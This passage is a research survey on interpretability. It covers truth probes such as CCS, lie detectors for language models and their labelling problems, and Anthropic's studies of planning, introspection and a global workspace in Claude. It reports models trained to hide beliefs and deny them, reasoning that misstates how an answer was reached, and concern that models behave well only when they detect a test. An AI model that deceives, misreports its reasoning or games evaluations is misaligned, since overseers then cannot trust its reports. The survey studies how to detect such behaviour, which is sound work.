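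Other researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that take spoken input. *Moir* (2026), which introduces another editing method, selects the six adjacent layers with the largest total tracing effect, although it says that the weights there "do not store facts in isolation". Tracing is a reasonable way to find a starting point, since the average pattern is fairly consistent across models. But Hase and colleagues' results give no reason to expect that tracing each fact separately would improve the choice.

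## Whether a language model represents what is true

A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome can answer "Rome" while the old answer remains recoverable from its weights. Ordinary training might produce a similar gap between what a model contains and what it outputs. Developers train language models to imitate human text, which includes common misconceptions, and then to give answers that people rate highly, which may include errors the raters miss. The hypothesis is that a model nevertheless represents truth internally, so that its activations distinguish true statements from false ones whatever it outputs.

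Such a marker would be most useful for questions that people can't answer themselves. But for those questions they also have no labels with which to train an ordinary probe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore looked for a method that needs no labels. (Jacob Steinhardt was one of the group.)

### Contrast-consistent search

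Contrast-consistent search (CCS) starts from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and turns each into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". One of the two is true, but CCS doesn't use labels that identify which. The researchers run the model on both texts and record its activations. They then subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, because otherwise a probe could just detect the last word.

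A linear probe converts the activations for each text into a probability that the text is true. Call these probabilities p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training changes only the probe, and minimises the average over all questions of

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures consistency. Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term rewards confidence. It is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0.

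Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to the statement and 0.2 to its negation. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. If the probe gave 0.5 to both, the consistency term would be 0 but the confidence term would be 0.25. To answer the question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Here that gives 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the higher accuracy, so their evaluation used labels for this one choice. They also describe a way to make the choice without labels in principle.

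### Compared with the model's own answers

The tests of CCS used ten datasets, including film reviews, story completion and common-sense questions. The averages are for five models and exclude a sixth because its training had included most of the datasets.

| Method | Accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| Model's own answers, adjusted so that half are "Yes" | 67.2% | 6.1 |
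| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7% | 2.4 |

CCS beat the adjusted answers by 4 points and depended less on the wording of the prompt. It did much better on the model T5 (71.5% against 58.8%) and slightly worse on RoBERTa. The labelled probe shows that the activations contained a lot of information that CCS missed. CCS also transferred between tasks. When trained only on Amazon reviews, it averaged 71.8% across the datasets, so it hadn't just learned a peculiarity of each one.

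To separate a model's knowledge from its output, Burns and colleagues put several questions with wrong answers before the real question. Most of the models were hardly affected, but the accuracy of the question-answering model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

This result bears most directly on the hypothesis, but none of the tests involved a model that was lying. The unfamiliar format of the added questions, rather than their false answers, may also have caused the drop in accuracy, since models behaved similarly when the answers were correct. CCS kept its accuracy only on activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the question. On activations from the decoder, which generates the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

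### Other features satisfy the same loss

The argument for CCS was that truth satisfies consistency rules that few other features satisfy. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the question can satisfy these rules as well as truth does.

A probe can reach the lowest possible loss with answers that depend only on whether the number of letters is even or odd. If the number is even, the probe gives 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text, and if it is odd, the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is 0.

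Another theorem shows that, with a correction to the loss, any probe can be altered to give any desired set of answers while its loss stays the same. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one, each probability p is replaced with 1 − p. In the example above, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer but leaves the consistency term at 0.01. The original confidence term would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, because it favours low probabilities for no good reason. Farquhar and colleagues therefore corrected it to treat high and low probabilities alike, which makes the total loss exactly the same for both probes.

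These theorems show that a low loss is no evidence that a probe has found truth. They don't show that training will find something other than truth, since a linear probe can't compute every property from the activations. What it finds depends on which features are prominent in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to find out.

In one of them, the language model Chinchilla processed film reviews, and CCS was used to classify whether each review was positive. CCS did this well until the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. Its accuracy then fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy. The probes differed only in their random starting values but found different features, so CCS also fails Regnault's test here.

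Real data wouldn't contain such words, so another experiment inserted the opinion of a character, Alice, on whether the review is positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. But a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the text, so the probes may not have tracked her opinion itself. A model tuned to follow instructions showed the effect clearly only when Alice repeated her view several times.

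Probes trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answer, and CCS had picked out a more prominent feature instead. This counts against CCS but leaves open whether language models represent what is true.

The consistency rule may not have been responsible for the original success of CCS. Burns and colleagues also tried simply taking the direction along which the two texts' activations differed most, which gave 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a later attempt to improve CCS, identifies the implicit assumption that once the researcher has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the most prominent difference left must be knowledge.

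Farquhar and colleagues doubt that so few features in a model behave like truth that researchers could list them and pick the right one. They reason that a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what many different groups believe. A conspiracy theorist's beliefs can be as consistent under negation as the facts are.

### Failure on the word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) made a broader objection that also applies to probes trained with labels. They tested CCS and a labelled probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell on LLaMA 30B (the model named in their summary, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*). They found that both failed to generalise "in very basic ways". For instance, the labelled probe failed on statements containing the word "not".

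A probe might detect closely associated words instead of truth. It would then accept both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". Levinstein and Herrmann argue that consistency alone can't identify truth, and that even if language models have beliefs, these methods are unlikely to measure them. A feature such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable" might agree with truth on every training example and differ elsewhere. They regard whether models have beliefs as largely an empirical question, and point out that a system often has to track the truth to achieve something else.

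### The geometry of truth

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded to these failures with a labelled dataset of simple statements about cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and added versions with "not". They also had to rule out that a probe was detecting probable text rather than truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. For the negated statements about Spanish words, the correlation between truth and the probability assigned by the largest model was −0.89, compared with 0.95 for the versions without "not".

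Control probes, trained on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. By contrast, probes trained on the truth of number comparisons correctly classified over 95% of the Spanish translations in the two larger models. A false comparison such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" has no obvious surface feature in common with a mistranslation.

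Larger models seem to represent truth in a more general way. In the smallest LLaMA-2 model, with 7 billion weights, the activations for statements comparing two numbers grouped by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. In the 13-billion-weight model, the activations separated true statements from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70-billion-weight model, the same direction separated true from false for both kinds of comparison.

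Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the models use these directions. They asked the model to label a translation as true or false, and added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one. They measured the effect as

effect = change in [P(TRUE) − P(FALSE)] / normal gap between true and false statements

Suppose this difference in probability averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and the edit raises the average for false ones to 0.45. The edit has raised it by 0.85, and the original gap was 1.0, so the effect is 0.85 / 1.0, or 0.85. A value of 1 means that the edited model labels false statements as true as confidently as it labels true ones.

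| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| City statements, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| City statements, CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

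Some of the city statements were negated. The simplest method subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones, and it had the largest effect on the smaller model. All three kinds of truth probe classified the translations about equally well, so comparing only their accuracy would have missed the difference in their effects.

The last row is a problem for the intervention test because a direction that only separates likely from unlikely text, and is a poor guide to truth, still had a large effect. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true translations are nearly always the probable ones. Repeating the test on negated translations, where the correlation is reversed, would separate the effect of truth from that of probability. The transfer results are better evidence for now, but they apply only to simple, uncontroversial statements in one family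 of models. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that such statements can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why training might produce a truth direction. In real text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so distinguishing the two kinds of text helps a model predict what comes next. A one-layer transformer trained on artificial data with this pattern first memorised individual facts and only later separated true from false.

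### Truth, belief and intent

Detecting lies requires more than finding a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Whether a statement is true is separate from whether the model believes it, and deception also requires an intention to mislead someone.

| Output | True? | Believed by the model? | Meant to deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | No | Yes | No |
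| Villain's line in a play | No | No | No |
| Lie | No | No | Yes |
| Fact chosen to mislead | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Marks and Tegmark chose facts that their models had very probably learned. For such facts, what is true matches what the model treats as true, so their probes could be tracking either.

Whether language models have beliefs is disputed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses a practical definition, under which a system has a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps us predict its behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, looks for beliefs by checking whether a model answers related questions consistently, and larger models pass these checks more often.

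The last row of the table matters because many proposed detectors look for statements that the model represents as false. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) studied three open models and found that some reliably deceive without saying anything false. Even a perfect falsehood probe would miss this kind of deception.

### Probes for deceptive answers

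In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish a model's activations when it was told to be honest from its activations when it was told to deceive. They reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated this work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens (words or fragments of words), but the code set the threshold so that 1% of individual tokens exceeded it, instead of 1% of replies. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2%.

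Even a false-positive rate of 1% is high if deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 replies are deceptive, the corrected probe flags about 73 of them, along with 999 honest ones.

Cooney and colleagues then compared several detectors on 31 open models that they had prompted to lie about trivia. Every detector worked better on more capable models. Next they fine-tuned two models to hide something. For example, some versions treated every user as female and used feminine forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged. Guessing would score 0.5.

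| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of Goldowsky-Dill's kind | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Fine-tuning caused only part of this drop. When the researchers produced the gender secret with a prompt alone, the first and last detectors in the table were already near chance, so they apparently don't generalise to this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably did cause its decline. The threshold also contributed to the drop, since the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell only from 0.91 to 0.75 for the first probe.

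Another language model, which read the liars' written reasoning, was best at detecting the trained lies, scoring 0.82. But it had an advantage, because the researchers had kept only examples in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Some researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would do better than probes. If one learned feature represented falsehood or deception, it might work where a plain probe had relied on something incidental, especially with few or unreliable labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features with ordinary ones across many datasets. Nearly every method scored perfectly on some datasets, while scores on one of the harder ones ranged from 0.551 to 0.856. Because the choice of method matters far more on some datasets than on others, a better score on a single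 dataset would be weak evidence for either approach.

Comparing sparse-autoencoder features with plain probes on classification in general doesn't test whether the features help people explore a model when nobody yet knows what to look for. But anyone who proposes one of these features as a lie detector should first compare it with a plain probe trained on the same examples.

### The missing labels

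All these scores depend on correct labels for which replies are honest and which are deceptive. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a typical rule, which counts a reply as a lie if the researchers told the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. The rule assumes that the instruction changed the model's answer but not its belief.

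Smith and colleagues argue that nobody currently has the labels needed to test a detector of strategic deception, by which they mean systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A false reply may be a trained reflex, much like an opossum playing dead. It may also be role-play. In one MASK scenario, the model is a Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House and has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a story in which the agent snaps to attention and gives his word that all is well. MASK's procedure would label this dishonest, but the model may simply have been writing fiction. (Larger models also tended to judge such prompts unlikely to occur in real use.)

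A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it rarely dropped the claim under ordinary questioning. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They conclude that Gemini may have been sincerely wrong about its identity, in which case a detector would be correct not to flag the claim.

Probes can also fail when a model plays a role. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 replies from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight published probes it tested failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. Comparing answers from the same character is a good control because a probe can't pass by detecting the instruction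 to play a part.

Fine-tuning a model to lie doesn't remove the labelling problem. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may say it without having any belief about the sky's colour. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that others had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They tested their own models on new tasks where a hidden belief about gender would matter. The better of the two base models assumed the intended gender in 78% of cases. This is reasonable evidence of a belief, since the tasks didn't always require using it.

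But establishing that a model believes the opposite of its answer is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can build test sets only from lies that existing methods can expose. A detector's score on those lies may be a poor guide to how well it detects other lies. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other evidence in an audit.

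## Whether language models plan ahead and can report their own states

A lie detector for language models is hard to check because nobody has an independent record of what a model believes. Some claims about a model's internal states are easier to test, because a researcher can change the state and predict what should follow. Researchers at Anthropic have done this with Claude, the company's family of language models, to test whether it plans a line of verse before writing it, can report what is in its activations, and has anything like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists attribute to the brain.

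Most of the evidence therefore comes from Anthropic, the developer of the models. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments exactly, because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, but several groups have tried similar ones on open models.

### Tracing how a model reaches a word

A language model writes one word at a time. To complete a rhyming couplet, it might choose words that make sense and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line, or it might choose the rhyme first and write towards it. Both methods can produce the same poem. But if the model plans ahead, its activations should represent the rhyming word before the line begins, and changing that representation should change the words that lead up to the rhyme.

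In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used attribution graphs, which show which features contributed to a particular output and by how much. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method.

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder to substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the blocks' outputs instead of reconstructing its input activations. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

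They then run a prompt. Because the substitute doesn't match the original model exactly, they add the differences back as error terms, which have no interpretation. They also copy the original model's attention patterns. With the error terms and attention patterns fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features and error terms. For example, if a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives an input of 10, 5 might come from a "Texas" feature, 3 from a feature for naming capitals and 2 from error terms. Each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph. Finally, the researchers remove the weak contributions and group similar features by hand.

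The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers test it by changing the features in Claude itself. For example, Claude correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude's answer changed to "Sacramento".

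### A rhyme chosen in advance

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues, who had expected Claude to improvise, used a graph of the model's computation to trace "rabbit" back to the line break before the second line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated both.

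When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". Earlier words in the line changed too. The original line used "like" to set up the comparison with a rabbit, while the new one used a transition that suited "habit". In another test, the researchers suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green", at one position at a time. This affected the final word only when they did it at the line break.

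They then inserted "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. For instance, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had originally written a line ending in "night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

This is good evidence that a word represented at the line break can direct the whole line, but the 70% figure doesn't measure how often Claude plans without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, the model may have improvised, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

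"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the published examples are successes. Since the method copies the attention patterns from the model, it can't explain why the model gathers information about the rhyme at the line break.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a later study from Anthropic, found a similar plan with a different tool. The researchers gave a newer Claude model the line "The soldier marched into the night". Before the model began the second line, its activations contained "fight", and it wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light" in the activations, the line ended in "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme.

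### Rhymes in open models

Results from other models are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) shifted the activations of open models towards a different rhyme. This worked at the last word of the first line in every model, but at the line break only in some, such as Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Success at the last word is weaker evidence of planning, because that word determines the sound the next line must match, and changing the sound would also change the rhyme of a model that improvises. However, the paper reports that steering also worked at the steps before the rhyme, and that there was some evidence of planning even in its smallest models.

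*Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict the rhyme from the activations of Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. The probes did best at the last word of the first line and at the line break. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model had a clear signal of planning at the line break. The probe results alone don't show that the models use this information.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, also found that larger Qwen-3 models plan more successfully, but that these models use little planning when they complete couplets. The larger ones nevertheless rhymed more than half the time, so a correct rhyme is not evidence of a plan. (Emmanuel Ameisen was also a core contributor to the original study.)

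The most direct attempt to repeat the experiment failed to find a plan at the line break. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) used open models that were, by its own estimate, between a hundred and a thousand times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing features at the line break had no effect on the rhyme for any model or word pair. But the study looked for features that directly promote a rhyming word, so it could have missed a plan stored in another form. Lindsey and colleagues instead traced causes backwards from a finished line, and their transcoders were much larger. The failure fits the idea that planning at the line break appears only in larger models, but the different search method or smaller transcoders could also explain it.

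### An account that differs from the calculation

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, and compared its explanation with an attribution graph. Claude had correctly answered 95. According to the graph, it had used two paths at once. One used the approximate sizes of the numbers to estimate a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, and a memorised table to get a final digit of 5. Together, these results give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

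When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before, so the question hadn't made the model switch to the school method.

The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in other contexts, such as tables of astronomical observations and academic references where the year depends on the volume number. In one reference, replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This supports the researchers' view that the feature performs addition, since 6 + 9 ends in 5 and 9 + 9 ends in 8. The researchers think the model's description of its arithmetic doesn't match its actual method because it learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to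 do arithmetic by a separate process.

A model's written reasoning can also misstate how it reached its answer. In another example, a user asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and said they had got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, and suppressing the features for "4" or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When asked for the square root of 64, which it could work out, the model reached 8 whatever answer the user suggested.

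### Inserting a known concept

These examples show that a model can be wrong about itself, but not that it always is. A correct report is harder to interpret than a wrong one. If a model writes that it is thinking about the sea, the report may be based on its activations, or it may imitate similar statements in its training text. Researchers usually have no independent record of the internal state to compare with the report.

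Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this problem by creating the state himself. For example, he obtained a direction for "all capitals" by recording a model's activations on text in capitals and subtracting its activations on a control text. He then told the model that someone might insert a thought into its activations, added the direction to its activations during the conversation, and asked whether it noticed anything. Anthropic had announced the experiments in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*.

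The insertion makes it possible to check three things:

- **Accuracy:** the researcher knows which concept is present and can compare it with the report.
- **Grounding:** if the report depends on the internal state, it should change when the researcher inserts a different concept or none.
- **Internality:** the model must not work out the answer from its own earlier words. A model that keeps mentioning the sea could notice this simply by reading its reply.

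In the successful cases, Claude had not yet written anything related to the concept when it said it noticed an inserted thought. For the capitals, it then described something like loudness or shouting. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models in the study, noticed and correctly identified the concept about 20% of the time at the most effective layer and strength. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that none of the production models gave a false alarm in 100 trials with nothing inserted.

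A positive report is therefore much more informative than a denial. Suppose half of all trials contain an insertion, and the model detects 20% of the insertions and never gives a false alarm. A denial then lowers the probability of an insertion only from 50% to about 44%. The false-alarm rate may not be exactly zero. If it were 3%, 100 trials would still have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms.

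Another experiment tested whether models use this ability without being asked to introspect. The researcher forced an unsuitable word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the word was intentional. The model normally answered that it was an accident. When the researcher inserted the concept of bread into the model's activations from before that reply, the model answered that the word was intentional. Its answer evidently depended on its earlier activations as well as the text. This second answer was wrong, because the researcher had chosen the word, so a report can depend on an internal state and still mislead.

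### What the reports leave open

Lindsey calls the ability to detect and name inserted concepts highly unreliable and dependent on context. Researchers can check only whether the model detects an insertion and names the right concept. If the model adds that the thought felt "overly intense", the experiment can't show whether this describes anything. An inserted direction is also an unusual disturbance, so noticing one doesn't show that a model can report the states that arise in ordinary use.

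The study also doesn't establish how the detection works. If an inserted direction simply makes the word "love" more likely, a model might say "I am thinking about love" without representing anything about its own state. Asking first whether the model notices an unexpected thought makes this explanation less likely, because "yes" is not the inserted word. But Lindsey didn't identify an internal representation of the fact that the model has a particular thought.

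In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the detection experiment extensively on large open models. These models could also detect insertions, but they often couldn't identify the concept. They tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple", and they needed fewer words of output to detect an insertion than to name the right concept. This suggests that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it is, which is a more limited ability than identifying the inserted concept directly.

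In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues likewise found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across various prompts. Detection was strongest when the model acted as the assistant it learned to play in later training. This fits Lindsey's finding that versions of Claude trained to avoid refusals did better, so some failures may reflect unwillingness to give such reports. Lindsey also co-wrote this study, so it isn't independent of the original.

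### Turning a theory of the brain into predictions

Global workspace theory describes the brain as a collection of specialised processes that work mostly in parallel and outside awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. People can then report it, hold it in mind and reason with it. The workspace has limited capacity, so most of what the brain processes never enters it.

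Gurnee and colleagues tested whether language models have an equivalent. They started with the first property, the ability to report, and looked for internal directions that tend to make the model say a particular word, immediately or later. They then tested whether the same directions had the theory's other properties.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the activations at the last layer. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts, and over the current word and all the later ones:

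J = average of (change at the last layer / change at this layer)

word scores = W × J × h

Here h is the list of activations at the layer, and W is the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for each word. (The full formula also rescales the result.) Suppose raising one activation by 1 raises the final score of "spider" by 3 in one text, 0 in a second and 3 in a third. The average is 2, so an activation of 4 adds 8 to the lens's score for "spider". Averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to say a word from the word's use in one sentence.

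Each word has its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the activations that a sum of a few such directions can produce, usually at most 25. Their main tests were on Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Predicted property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model can report the contents | Ask it to think of a sport, then swap "soccer" for "rugby" | The new item reached the top five answers in 88% of trials |
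| It can control them on request | Ask it to think about citrus fruit while it copies an unrelated sentence | Target words appeared in many trials, and almost never without the instruction |
| It reasons with them | Swap an unspoken step, such as "spider" for "ant" in a question about legs | The answer changed to match in 70% of trials |
| Many processes can use them | Swap "France" for "China" in questions about capitals, languages and continents | The answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials |
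| Automatic processing doesn't need them | Swap "Spanish" for "French" after a Spanish passage | Claude named French as the language, but still continued the passage in Spanish |

The first result is the least surprising, because the researchers built the lens to find directions that lead to words. The others are more informative, and the result for reasoning has a good control. Swaps of the intermediate step ("spider") took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer ("8"), so the model was apparently using the step before it had worked out the answer. The control is needed because the direction for "spider" might already contain some of the answer, and swapping it would then change the answer without affecting any reasoning.

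Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activations. They found a direction for each unspoken step without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the part outside changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they prevented the change from re-entering the J-space in later layers. This is strong evidence that the model's reasoning on these questions depends on a small, identifiable part of its activations.

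The fourth prediction held less well. Doubling the strength of the swap raised successes to only 101 out of 192. The swap worked best for countries and badly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that the lens doesn't find.

### Automatic and deliberate processing

The fifth prediction matters most for self-reports, because it implies that a model uses some information it isn't in a position to report. Claude can continue a text with line breaks at a regular width, which requires tracking the number of characters. While it did so, no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer. The information was evidently available in both cases but entered the J-space only when the question required it.

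Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each word, except those for words the model was about to say. The strongest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but barely affected performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

The researchers say that one could define "automatic" tasks as those that survive without the J-space, but then the prediction could never fail. The tests with Spanish and with line breaks avoid this problem because the researchers chose them as clear examples of the distinction. For most other tasks, they admit that they can't predict whether the model will need the J-space.

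The researchers also removed J-space directions while Claude described its own experience. Claude's language became more mechanical and detached, but the same thing happened when it described someone else's experience, so the effect isn't specific to reports about itself.

If models reason with the same representations they use to speak, teaching a model what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" partway through tasks. They then gave it transcripts in which an agent had made up a software bug, and asked for a progress report without prompting it to reflect. The training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the J-space directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained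 model's score to 0.22, but didn't change the score of the model without this training. On a second test of deception, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement, so the training must also have worked in other ways.

### Which parts of the theory fit

Several of the theory's predictions about structure also held. The J-space had meaningful content only in the middle layers, from just over a third of the way through the model until shortly before the end. About 25 of its directions were active at once, and they never explained more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Later parts of the network also amplified these directions much more than other directions, as expected if many processes read from the workspace.

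Some attention heads seemed to specialise in copying J-space content from one word to another. Disabling the top 1% of them reduced the rate at which Claude reported an inserted concept from 54% to 9%, but disabling random heads in the same layers did not. This begins to explain how a model can report an insertion, but not how it recognises the concept as foreign.

In the brain, information is thought to enter the workspace through a sudden, all-or-nothing transition called ignition. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similar transition in the model by giving it a blend of two country names. In early layers, the activations changed gradually as the blend shifted from one country to the other, but from about the layer where the workspace begins, they switched abruptly. The researchers say it is unclear whether this switch matches the competition for entry that the theory describes.

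Other parts of the theory don't fit. The brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back to earlier areas, but a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction while it computes each word. Gurnee and colleagues also found no clear evidence of separate, specialised modules outside the J-space. They take no position on whether any of this involves subjective experience.

### Limits and outside views

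The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. It shows which concepts are present but not how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to several different thoughts. The researchers can't interpret some of its output. They also don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space, which is a large gap because this selection is central to the original theory.

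Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the study, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific model that inspired much of the work (Anthropic, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, say that the report was still changing during their discussions with Anthropic, partly in response to their questions. Their involvement probably improved the study, but it was closer to peer review than to an independent test.

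Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model, which confirms that outsiders can use the tool. To test the theory independently, they would need to repeat the swaps, removals and controls on models that Anthropic didn't train. *J-Space* also concludes that the original study doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

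## Whether good behaviour in a safety test depends on recognising the test

Before developers release a language model, they test whether it will deceive people, sabotage work or help with crimes. Suppose a model does none of these things in any test. Training may have made it well behaved in general, or it may behave well only when it detects a test. Its answers would be the same in either case, so more tests of the same kind wouldn't show which is true. Asking the model whether it has noticed a test isn't reliable either, because the question itself suggests that it is being tested.

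A researcher can test between the two explanations by weakening the model's internal representation of being tested. The model should misbehave more often if its good behaviour depends on recognising the test, and should behave the same if it is well behaved in general. As with patching, the researcher also needs a control, which here means altering unrelated directions by the same amount.

### Separating test prompts from ordinary ones

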